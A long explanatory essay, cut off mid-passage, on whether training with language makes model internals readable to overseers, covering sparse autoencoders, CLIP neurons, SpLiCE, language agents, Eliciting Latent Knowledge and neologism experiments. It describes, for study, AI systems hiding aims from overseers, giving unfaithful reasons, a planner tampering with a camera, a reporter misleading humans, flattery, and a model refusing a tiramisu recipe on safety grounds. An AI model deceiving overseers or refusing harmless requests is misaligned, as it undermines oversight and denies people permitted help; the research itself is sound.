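# Does training with language make a model's internals easier for human overseers to read?

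## Training with language and what it means to read a model

Language supervision is any training signal that consists of natural language, such as photo captions, names of concepts, instructions to a robot, or running text. Engineers adopted it mainly because text is plentiful and training on it makes models more capable. It may also make a model's internals easier to read. People think and argue in words, so a model that learned from words might sort the world roughly as people do, and someone who looks inside it might find concepts that people can name.

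Whether that benefit is real matters most to an overseer, meaning anyone whose job is to check a model that others will rely on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, point out that a behavioural test can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and that outputs can hide an intent to deceive. So overseers also look inside the model, where they find numbers. To write a safety rule about those numbers, they need a true description of what the numbers do, such as "the part that responds to requests for weapons".

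### Representations, features and two tools for finding them

When a network processes an image or a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which is the layer's representation of the input. The base version of BERT, a language model, turns a sentence into 768 numbers, which are a point in a space with 768 axes. A feature is a neuron (one axis) or a direction (a fixed mixture of axes) that responds to some property of the input, such as the presence of a dog.

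Early researchers hoped to read neurons one at a time, but many neurons turned out to respond to several things that people see as unrelated. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks store more features than their activation spaces have axes, so features have to share axes. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. They also argue that in some parts of a network a single axis need not mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing what the model computes.

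Researchers search a model's activations for concepts mostly with probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe starts from a human concept, while a sparse autoencoder starts from the activations. To build a probe, a researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, such as negation, records the activations, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A probe also cannot find a concept that nobody thought to look for.

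A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector *h* as a sum of a few of them, typically under a loss of the form

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *z* lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary. Some versions simply fix the number of active entries. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a study of how well people understand vision models, used dictionaries of 7,680 entries for most of their models and let 38 be active at a time.

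That loss doesn't refer to words. A person or a language model names each entry afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most and writing down what they have in common. According to Barez and colleagues, two dictionaries whose training runs differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features, so it is safer to treat a sparse autoencoder as one workable description of the activations than as a list of the model's parts.

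### How language enters training

The best-studied way to train a vision model with language is caption matching, in which the model learns to work out which caption goes with which image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained this way on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online.

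Named concept labels are more direct. Annotators mark each image for a list of properties, such as a bird's wing colour, and the model learns to predict the marks. Concept bottleneck models must then base their final answer on those predictions alone. Agents receive language as instructions or as descriptions of what they are doing. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written command and outputs a robot's movements. Language models such as the GPT series are trained to predict text, so language is both the input and the target.

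We shouldn't expect these ways of training with language to make models equally easy to read, because they differ in how tightly they tie a word to anything inside the model. A concept label ties one particular output to one word, at least on the training data. Caption matching ties a whole caption to a whole image. An instruction affects the network only by determining which movements count as correct, and text prediction ties words to other words.

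Models trained with and without language also can't be cleanly separated, because ordinary class labels are words too. An image classifier receives the label "tiger" as an integer, but people decided which photographs belong under that word, and the classifier learns their grouping. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes captions as fine-grained labels. In its model ALIGN, which resembles CLIP, a text encoder produces the set of weights that an ordinary classifier would store for each class. The practical difference is that free text has no fixed list of classes, whereas the large earlier systems that Radford and colleagues mention were limited to 1,000 and 18,291 classes.

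Image models trained without labels or captions, such as DINOv3, still see written words, because their training photographs contain shop signs and book covers. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, drew words onto background images and checked which words lay close together inside several vision models. In the two largest versions of DINOv3, a country's capital was among the ten nearest neighbours of the country's name, out of 1,560 candidates, in 60% of 60 cases. The figure was 55% for a CLIP model, but under 2% for an untrained network and for the older DINOv2 models, so the effect seems to need a large and recent model.

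### What CLIP's loss rewards and what it leaves free

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector of length one in a shared space, and the dot product of two such vectors (their cosine similarity) measures how well an image and a caption match. Training proceeds in batches of *N* pairs. For images *x* and captions *y*, the loss in one direction is

$$L_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

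The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image *i*. The temperature *τ* controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. A second term swaps images and captions, using the probability of the right image given a caption. CLIP averages the two terms, and ALIGN adds them. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch had about a billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 were correct. They started the temperature at 0.07 and let training adjust it.

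Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a lighthouse, each with its own caption. If each image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other, dividing by 0.07 gives 4.29 and 2.86, whose exponentials are about 72.6 and 17.4. The probability of the right caption is therefore 72.6 / (72.6 + 17.4), or about 0.81, and the loss is −ln 0.81, or about 0.21. Matching captions to images gives the same loss, so the average over both directions is also 0.21. Assigning both captions equal probability would give a loss of 0.69. If training lowered the mismatched similarity to 0.10, the probability would rise to about 0.95 and the loss would fall to about 0.06.

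The loss therefore depends only on the margin between right and wrong pairings. If the similarities had been 0.80 and 0.70, the loss would still be 0.21. A picture of a dog has to lie closer to the words "a dog" than to the other captions in the batch, but it need not lie close to those words in absolute terms. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes how CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate cones of the shared space, which the loss permits.

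The training loss leaves much of the model's internal structure open. Rotating all image and caption vectors together leaves every similarity unchanged, so the loss gives no meaning to any single coordinate of the shared space. It compares whole captions with whole images, and no term links the word "red" to a particular feature. If dogs were only ever contrasted with lighthouses, the model would only need to tell animals from buildings. Large batches make the task harder because they contain other dogs, but the model still only has to learn differences that show up in captions. The loss also applies only to the final vectors, so any internal computation that produces the same vectors scores equally well.

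CLIP guarantees a link between language and the model's output. Given a phrase, the model can compute its vector and rank images by how similar their vectors are to it. Radford and colleagues count this link as an important advantage over most image-only methods. An overseer would also like the internal features that produce the output to be linked to language, but the training objective doesn't require that.

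### Three parts of legibility

A feature is legible to the extent that a person can name what it responds to, the name is accurate, and knowing it helps the person predict or correct what the model does. In practice, a feature can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, draws nearly the same distinctions, assessing semantic interpretability, mechanistic faithfulness and behavioural utility separately.

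Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature whose obvious name is wrong. The feature belongs to a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and activates on words beginning with S. Its F1 score as a detector of such words (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, with 1 as perfect) is 0.81, and anyone who looked at its top examples would call it "starts with S". Yet it does not activate on "short", a word that the model can spell. A different feature, specific to "short", carries the first-letter information there. This happens because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for two. An overseer who trusted the name and switched off "starts with S" would not change how the model handles "short".

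A feature labelled "harmful requests" could have the same kind of gap as a first-letter feature, and there it would matter more. To find out how common such gaps are, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature activated on them. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (about 2%) on at most a fifth. These rates may understate the problem, because the sample leaned towards simpler features after the method had filtered out most of the others. The examples people normally use to name a feature also don't show whether it will fail in this way.

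A name can also fail because it rests on too narrow a sample. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined a neuron using different sets of text. Among questions from Quora, the ones that activated it most were all about the meaning of songs, while the top sentences from Wikipedia were about events with dates.

An accurate explanation of a model's internals is not necessarily useful either. Barez and colleagues suggest intervening on a feature to test whether removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether the effect stays within what the feature's name covers. They add that a correct account of a mechanism does not automatically let anyone control the behaviour.

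Legibility concerns one feature at a time, whereas shared ontology concerns the whole vocabulary. A model and its overseer share an ontology when they divide the world into the same kinds, so that a word picks out the same things for both. In one case where this fails, a vision model shown a fox, a starfish and a cat picked the cat as the odd one out, whereas people pick the starfish (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model like that might still have an accurate "cat" feature, so checking features one at a time would not reveal that it groups things differently from people.

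The condition also depends on who the overseer is. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, observe that the word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to a patient, and that a concept with a familiar name can have a meaning incompatible with the user's own. The post *deconfusing ontology in ai alignment*, on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, raises a more basic doubt about whether a network has a single set of categories at all. It may instead have only abstractions scattered through its layers, or several sets of categories at different depths. If so, a model and a person might share categories at one layer but not at another.

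### Three views of what language does

On one view, models learn human concepts from language because captions and labels follow human categories, and a model can do well on them only by learning those categories.

Another view is that language gives models human words without the meanings humans attach to them. Researchers called one neuron the "sentiment neuron" because it tracks the sentiment of a text well. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) would prefer a new word for it, because it tracks a machine concept that overlaps with the human one. The Alignment Research Center treats the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as an open problem central to alignment.

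The remaining view is that shared concepts come from the world, whether or not a model is trained with language. Its best-known form, the platonic representation hypothesis, is the idea that models trained separately on similar tasks tend towards similar representations. If this is right, training on captions mostly adds names to categories that a model would have formed anyway.

If language supplies the concepts, adding or removing captions while keeping the images the same should change the kind of features a model learns. If the world supplies them, the features should change little. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Data or Language Supervision*, using CLIP and the self-supervised model DINO. The views also differ on whether a name still fits when inputs are unlike those that suggested it. If models have only the names, the name should often fail on such inputs.

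Those who expect convergence think the gap between human and machine concepts will shrink as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman systems to widen it, and cite a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo whose underlying idea nobody has yet explained. For an overseer, the practical disagreement is whether someone who knows the names predicts and corrects a model better than someone who sees only its outputs. If not, the view that language gives models human concepts would be weakened most, because it implies that the words will mean what the overseer takes them to mean.

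## The view that language gives models human concepts

The argument for this view has three premises:

- People's words record the distinctions that people find useful.
- A model that has to match or predict those words has to encode the distinctions.
- If training ties an encoding to words, a person can read the encoding in words.

The premise about words is the least controversial. Speakers have little reason to keep a word for a distinction that nobody needs, and people who caption photographs mostly describe what they expect readers to care about. People can also combine words. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) describes language as a way to express visual abstractions so that people can understand them and combine them into richer descriptions.

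Training on captions might teach a model human concepts because captioning a picture often requires them. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that captioning a photograph from a stadium requires recognising the sport, and perhaps the players. A small change in a face can change what a picture is about. They expect the text half of a model like CLIP to learn abstract topics, as language models generally do. For the two halves to produce matching outputs, either the text half must lose those topics or the image half must develop visual counterparts. Goh and colleagues call the second outcome "inverse grounding", because researchers usually hope for the opposite, that images will improve a language model's understanding of the world. CLIP's loss rewards only distinctions that separate one caption from another, but a defender of this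 view can reply that 400 million captions contain most of the distinctions people write down.

CLIP is also the clearest case for describing a model's encoding in words, because it represents images and text as vectors in the same space. If an image's vector were a mixture of the vectors for the words that describe the image, people could learn what the model had encoded by recovering that mixture.

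### Neurons that respond to a picture and to its name

The best-known evidence for this view dates from March 2021, when Goh and colleagues examined the image encoders of several CLIP models, chiefly a mid-sized one called RN50x4. They relied mainly on two methods, feature visualization and dataset examples. Feature visualization adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to maximize one neuron's activation. Dataset examples are the existing images that activate the neuron most strongly. The researchers also rendered English words as images and noted which ones each neuron responded to.

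Neuron 244 of RN50x4 responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of him, and to a picture of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it with a person detector from Inception v1, an older image classifier. That detector responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn faces or to text. The two networks differ in more than their use of captions, so this comparison can't show that captions caused the difference.

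In its announcement of the work, OpenAI described most neurons in RN50x4 as "readily interpretable". In the paper, the researchers sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense separately, and 6% made no sense to them. These figures show how often the researchers could find a name for what a neuron responded to, whether or not that name was right.

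The researchers checked a few neurons more closely. For a "Donald Trump" neuron, they collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and labelled them by hand. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations had to do with Trump. Images that activated it more weakly included some of people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence.

Goh and colleagues compared these neurons to cells that neuroscientists had found in people. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and to her written name. It did not respond to pictures of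 Catwoman that didn't show Berry. Of the 993 units (single neurons or small clusters) recorded, 132 responded to at least one picture, and only eight of these responded selectively to an individual and to the matching name. A later study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep reflects contents, not sequence of events*, found 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, of which 86 also responded to the written name.

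The parallel is suggestive, but neither team claimed that one neuron stands for one concept. Quian Quiroga and colleagues noted that some of their units responded to more than one person, and that they had time to test only a tiny share of possible images. Goh and colleagues avoid the term "concept neuron" because people might read too much into the finding. They think of CLIP's neurons as visual topics, since the Spider-Man neuron also responds to ordinary spiders. Because CLIP's neurons also respond to written words, an attacker can fool the model with a handwritten label.

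How the neurons combine may be better evidence that CLIP's categories are human. English has far more words for emotions than RN50x4 has emotion neurons, so Goh and colleagues worked out which image neurons raise the score of a caption such as "I feel jealous". Jealousy came out as success plus grumpiness, and boredom as relaxation plus grumpiness. To check the method, they raised the activation of the top neuron for each emotion on a blank image, and the score of the matching word rose. Compressing the whole set of emotion words to two factors roughly recovered the two axes psychologists use for mood, pleasantness and arousal.

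The researchers started from words here, so some of this order must come from the text encoder. This is consistent with the view that the image encoder takes its categories from language. The model also picked up associations that few people would defend. For example, the caption about feeling "pressured" drew on a neuron for Asian culture.

Some concepts have no dedicated neuron. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, yet they never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspect the information lies along a direction in activation space or in some more complicated shape. Reading such concepts requires working with whole vectors.

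### SpLiCE: rewriting an image's vector as a list of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, express the vector CLIP computes for an image as a weighted sum of the vectors it computes for a few words.

They first choose the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, after removing near-duplicates, from the captions of LAION-400M, a large public collection of images and text. CLIP's text encoder turns each one into a vector. Because CLIP places image and text vectors in separate regions of the space, they then subtract the average image vector from every image vector and the average word vector from every word vector, and rescale the results to length one.

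Ideally they would find the shortest list of words whose weighted sum points in almost the same direction as the image's vector. Since that is hard to compute, they solve an easier problem:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Here *z* is the image's vector, each column of *C* is the vector of one word or phrase, and *w* lists the 15,000 weights. The two terms serve the same purposes as in a sparse autoencoder's loss, and a larger *λ* leaves fewer words with nonzero weights. Adding the average image vector back to *Cw* and rescaling gives a rebuilt vector that can replace the original.

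Suppose three word vectors were at right angles to one another and an image's similarities to them were 0.60, 0.45 and 0.10. The best weight for each word would be its similarity minus *λ*, or zero if that is negative. With *λ* at 0.25, the weights would be 0.35, 0.20 and 0, so the third word would be dropped. Real word vectors can't all be at right angles, because there are 15,000 of them in only 512 dimensions. Giving weight to one word therefore lowers the best weight for its near-synonyms, so a solver has to find all the weights together.

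The weights can't be negative because most concepts have no opposite. "Night" may be the opposite of "day", but a negative weight on "tiger" has no clear meaning. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the rebuilt vectors matched the originals slightly better, but the words fitted human captions less well.

SpLiCE's dictionary is fixed in advance and consists of words, unlike a sparse autoencoder's. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026), which applies SpLiCE to text vectors, describes this as SpLiCE's advantage because nobody has to interpret the entries afterwards.

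For ImageNet photographs of curly-coated retrievers, the top words across the class included "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which together fairly describe a black retriever with a poodle's curls. The words can also reveal facts about a dataset. For monarch butterflies they included "lilac flowers", and the researchers then found that nearly half of the butterfly pictures in the validation set contained purple flowers. For kimonos, however, the seventh most common word was "doll", although every picture showed a real person.

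SpLiCE assumes that CLIP's vector for an image of two things is roughly the sum of the vectors for each. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank image. The best-fitting weights for the two separate vectors were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average, and the weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with CLIP's vector for the combined image. So the assumption is roughly right, but the sum does not account for a good deal of the combined image's vector.

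One can measure what the words preserve by having CLIP classify images using the rebuilt vectors instead of the originals. In the first four tests below, each image had about 20 to 35 words.

| Test | Original CLIP | Rebuilt from words | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 90% | 86% | Bhalla and colleagues |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67% | 66% | Bhalla and colleagues |
| STL10 (ten kinds of object) | 96% | 96% | Bhalla and colleagues |
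| VOC 2007 (objects) | 92% | 83% | Bhalla and colleagues |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 61.9% | 42.9% | Peirone and colleagues |

The words describe broad categories well but fine ones poorly. Bhalla and colleagues explain that many ImageNet classes are animal species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words can't describe. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably, but an overseer can only do that for concepts they already know to look for. Vectors rebuilt from 512 words per image matched CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, but few people could make sense of a list that long.

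The rebuilt vectors are also not very close to the originals. By cosine similarity, the word dictionary often did no better than a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the gap to "noise" in CLIP's vectors that carries no meaning. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that a fixed list of words may miss the model's own concepts. They prove that some reconstruction error is unavoidable if the word vectors can't reproduce the model's true concept directions. But this may not explain much of SpLiCE's error, because fifteen thousand word vectors will normally span all 512 dimensions. The limit to a few non-negative weights probably causes more of the error.

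Peirone and colleagues tried to keep more of the information with a successor called GRACE, which is trained to preserve how similar images are to one another rather than to match each image's vector closely. It scored 48.0% on ImageNet, better than SpLiCE but still well below CLIP. To test whether GRACE's words capture what people notice, they used a benchmark where people had rated how alike pairs of videos were. Comparing GRACE's word weights gave a correlation of 0.56 with those ratings, against 0.52 for the underlying model. The correlation fell to 0.42 when they scored GRACE's rebuilt vectors in the same way as the underlying model, so the gain came from comparing the words directly.

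The most useful result for an overseer comes from an experiment in which Bhalla and colleagues edited CLIP's vectors for photographs of celebrities. They set the weights on the words "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, then had CLIP classify the rebuilt vectors. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. So the words corresponded to something the classifier used, and removing it had a fairly contained effect. However, the edit only works on a system that runs on the rebuilt vectors, and using them already lowers accuracy somewhat.

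Bhalla and colleagues also ran a user study with twenty images the model had classified correctly. Participants rated SpLiCE's words as more relevant to the images and more informative than explanations from two earlier methods. They did not have to predict what the model would do.

### Agents that keep their plans in sentences

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a different argument for language as an aid to oversight. They use "language agent" to mean a program that repeatedly calls a language model and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in text files. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each character has a written backstory and a growing list of written observations. The program uses the language model to pick out the memories that matter, draw general conclusions from them, and then write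 a plan for the day, which the character acts on.

An overseer can find out what such an agent is trying to do by reading its files. The sentences in them affect its behaviour because the surrounding program feeds them back into the model whenever the agent chooses what to do next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that a less capable AI system could check the plans automatically and stop the agent if a plan looked dangerous. They note that the agent only has to behave as though it had beliefs and desires for the argument to work, whether or not it really has them. In a later reply to a critic, Kirk-Giannini stresses that the argument is about the risk of people losing control of an AI system, not of people misusing one.

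This argument doesn't imply that anyone can read activations. The files are legible because programmers chose to store text in them, and they would be just as legible if no one understood any of the language model's neurons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that language agents may not bring much progress in understanding networks from the inside. They compare the model to a human brain, whose neurons we can't read either, though we can often explain a person's actions by their reasons. Natural language autoencoders are an attempt to make activations readable too, by translating them into text.

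One objection is that the language model might have aims that it leaves out of the files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs drive an agent, and that it could follow a long-term plan only by writing it into the agent's memory, where an overseer could see it. The first part of that reply is weaker now that developers train language models specifically to act as agents. The second part depends on an overseer being able to recognise a plan from its wording.

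They also discuss a 2023 experiment in which a hint in the prompt swayed language models' answers, but the models didn't mention the hint when giving their reasons. They respond that an agent's prompts would not contain such hints, and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. If a written plan can leave out what produced an action, reading it can give an overseer a clear but wrong account.

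### Where the rival views disagree

Those who think language gives models only names hold that a model can match human words without encoding human distinctions. On their account, the model only needs something that tracks the words well enough during training. They can accept that SpLiCE produces a list of familiar words and that an agent's files contain ordinary English, because neither fact shows what the words stand for inside the model.

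Those who expect concepts to come from the world can accept that models encode human distinctions and that people can read them in words. They reject one interpretation of the premise about words, which is that the distinctions in our vocabulary reflect human needs and that a learner without language would miss them. Goh and colleagues came close to the view that concepts come from the world. They found that CLIP's neurons form a rough hierarchy, with birds, dogs and string instruments each grouped together. This hierarchy is much like the one behind ImageNet's classes, although nobody had given that one to CLIP. They suggested that such hierarchies might be universal among learning systems.

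## The view that language gives models names without shared meaning

The argument that a model can match people's words without sharing their meanings starts from an old problem about translation.

### From rabbits to training captions

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider had translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" might instead mean undetached rabbit parts, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its parts and a stage of its life, so pointing can't settle which is meant. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the local words for "same" and "one". By adjusting those translations, the linguist can make any of the candidates fit the answers. Quine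 concluded that incompatible translations could fit everything speakers ever say and do, and that no fact would make one of them right. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of translation.

Quine's example shouldn't worry an overseer much. A feature that responds to undetached rabbit parts is active on the same pictures as a feature that responds to rabbits, so someone who calls it "rabbit" will still predict perfectly when it is active. The practical problem arises when two possible meanings fit every example anyone has looked at but differ on others.

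Suppose a model like CLIP trains on photographs captioned "an ambulance". Each shows a boxy van with coloured stripes, and nothing else in the training data looks like that. The model might learn a "patient transport" feature, which responds to vehicles equipped to carry patients, or a "striped van" feature, which responds to the shape and the stripes. Both features would be active on the same training images. If they also raised an image's similarity to the caption by the same amount, the loss would be identical whichever one the model learned. A person who looked at the top images for either feature would name it "ambulance".

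Suppose the image is instead a motorcycle ambulance with a patient in its sidecar, and the rival caption "a motorcycle" has a similarity of 0.25. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, a model with the "patient transport" feature gives "an ambulance" a probability of 0.67, while a model with the "striped van" feature gives it 0.33. Only the "striped van" model would misclassify a striped ice-cream van as an ambulance.

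Checking more images can still miss a rare difference between two features. If the features disagree on a fraction *ε* of images, a random sample of *n* images contains no disagreement with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. When they disagree on one image in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will miss the difference about 90% of the time. The harm is limited at that rate, because the wrong name would mislead an overseer on only one ordinary image in 10,000. The wrong name becomes dangerous if the rare cases become common after deployment, or if something searches for them.

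### A reporter that answers as people would

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system in which a search could find exactly those cases. An AI guards a diamond. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A planner then picks the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

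An obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply the right answers in simple cases, so this is a form of language supervision. But two different reporters would give those answers. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. They have the same loss because they agree on every training question, but their answers differ once the planner finds a theft that people can't detect. If the people who label the data make even one mistake, training favours the human simulator, because copying the mistake gives it a lower loss.

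Translation is hard because the predictor may not represent the world in the categories people use. A person might track the diamond's location with categories such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might only record what occupies each point in space, so a translator would have to work out from those points which human category applies. Christiano and colleagues compare the translator to a dictionary whose entries depend on the details of one particular predictor. The human simulator needs no such dictionary because it only has to read the predicted video. ARC, which published the report, calls learning the mapping from the predictor's representation to human categories the core difficulty.

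Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to make training prefer the translator. One was to penalise a reporter that would work with many different predictors, as the human simulator would, but a bad reporter could memorise the predictor it trained with and give nonsense answers for any other. Another was to penalise reporters that read the end of the predictor's computation, where the finished video appears, but a bad reporter could answer "safe" as soon as the computation had determined that people would believe the diamond was safe.

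These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe one plausible way for it to fail, though they think it plausible at first sight that simple training would produce an honest translator. They have shown that training on human answers doesn't guarantee shared meaning, but their method can't establish how often such training fails to produce it.

### New words for a model's own categories

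If a model's categories don't match ours, using our words for them can lead to mistakes. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues assume that some concepts belong only to people and some only to machines, and they expect even the ones that look shared to differ on close inspection. They also think familiar names encourage researchers to see human-like things in networks because they hope to find them. They propose coining new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts.

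One objection is that people can describe an unfamiliar concept with words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that the description could be long and cumbersome. It would be like having to explain what a house is every time you mentioned one. This concession narrows their claim considerably, because an overseer can still read a long description in ordinary words. The remaining dispute is over how long such descriptions would have to be and whether they would be correct.

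To teach a model a new word, researchers add it to the vocabulary, freeze the rest of the model, and adjust only the new word's embedding (the vector that represents it) until prompts containing the word produce the desired responses. In one experiment, they trained a word for what Google's Gemma scores as a good response. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to responses that were "extremely" good in this sense and 3.2 to responses that were "extremely not" good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense, it declined on safety grounds. Refusals were often the responses it scored lowest.

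Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then tested whether a model could explain its new words. They trained Gemma-3-4B on seven words, each for a different behaviour, and asked it questions about what each word meant. A stronger model condensed the answers into an instruction. They then replaced the new word in the prompt with this instruction and measured how much of the behaviour remained. They also tried single words that Gemma had given as synonyms. The percentages below show how far each prompt moved Gemma from its normal behaviour towards that of the training examples.

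| Trained behaviour | New word | Description in ordinary words | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Ordinary language worked well here, which counts against the idea that it can't describe what a model has learned. But this was a fairly easy test, because the researchers had chosen behaviours that people already have words for.

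Gemma's single-word synonyms were stranger, such as "lack" for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms", though they relied on their own judgement that people would not understand "lack" this way. Other odd synonyms may come from the embedding used to start training a word. The researchers started the flattery word from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "unique" and "unmatched".

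In another experiment, which came closer to a machine concept, the researchers trained a new word to mean responses that are more probable under a Gemini model than a reference response. Prompts with the new word produced such a response 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples. The concept is easy to describe, but the description would not help a person much in picking out the responses that qualify.

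### Concepts with no human counterpart

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They imagine a feature that activates on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, and a late branch that changes a program's result. A person might call it "violated expectation", but the feature might track something more specific that the phrase only approximates.

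They support the possibility with a counting argument. Every way of dividing a network's internal states into two groups is a possible distinction, and there are far more of these than short descriptions. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 joint states, which can be divided in 2¹⁰²⁴ ways, or about 10³⁰⁸. An alphabet of 30 symbols allows only about 10¹⁴⁸ strings of 100 characters, so nearly all the divisions have no description that short. If the number of states is infinite, some divisions have no finite description.

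This tells us little about trained models, since the same counting would apply to a panel of ten light switches. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these divisions play no part in what a network computes. They also expect human and model categories to overlap heavily, because language models learn mostly from human text. Their examples of alien representations are hypothetical.

Pierucci and colleagues make a stronger point about how researchers search for features. Probes look only for human concepts, and researchers usually judge other features by whether they can name them, so published results would look familiar even if models contained many unfamiliar features. Pierucci and colleagues propose to separate finding a feature from interpreting it. Researchers could locate a feature, measure when it is active and test what happens when they change it before knowing what it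 means, and an overseer could monitor it without a name for it.

Chess provides real candidates for unfamiliar concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside it for concepts that human players lack. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a vector *v* with few nonzero entries such that

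$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\ge v\cdot z_t^{-}$$

at each step *t*, where *z⁺* stands for the activations along the preferred line and *z⁻* for those along a worse one. For some concepts they reversed the inequality, because a plan can also aim to avoid something.

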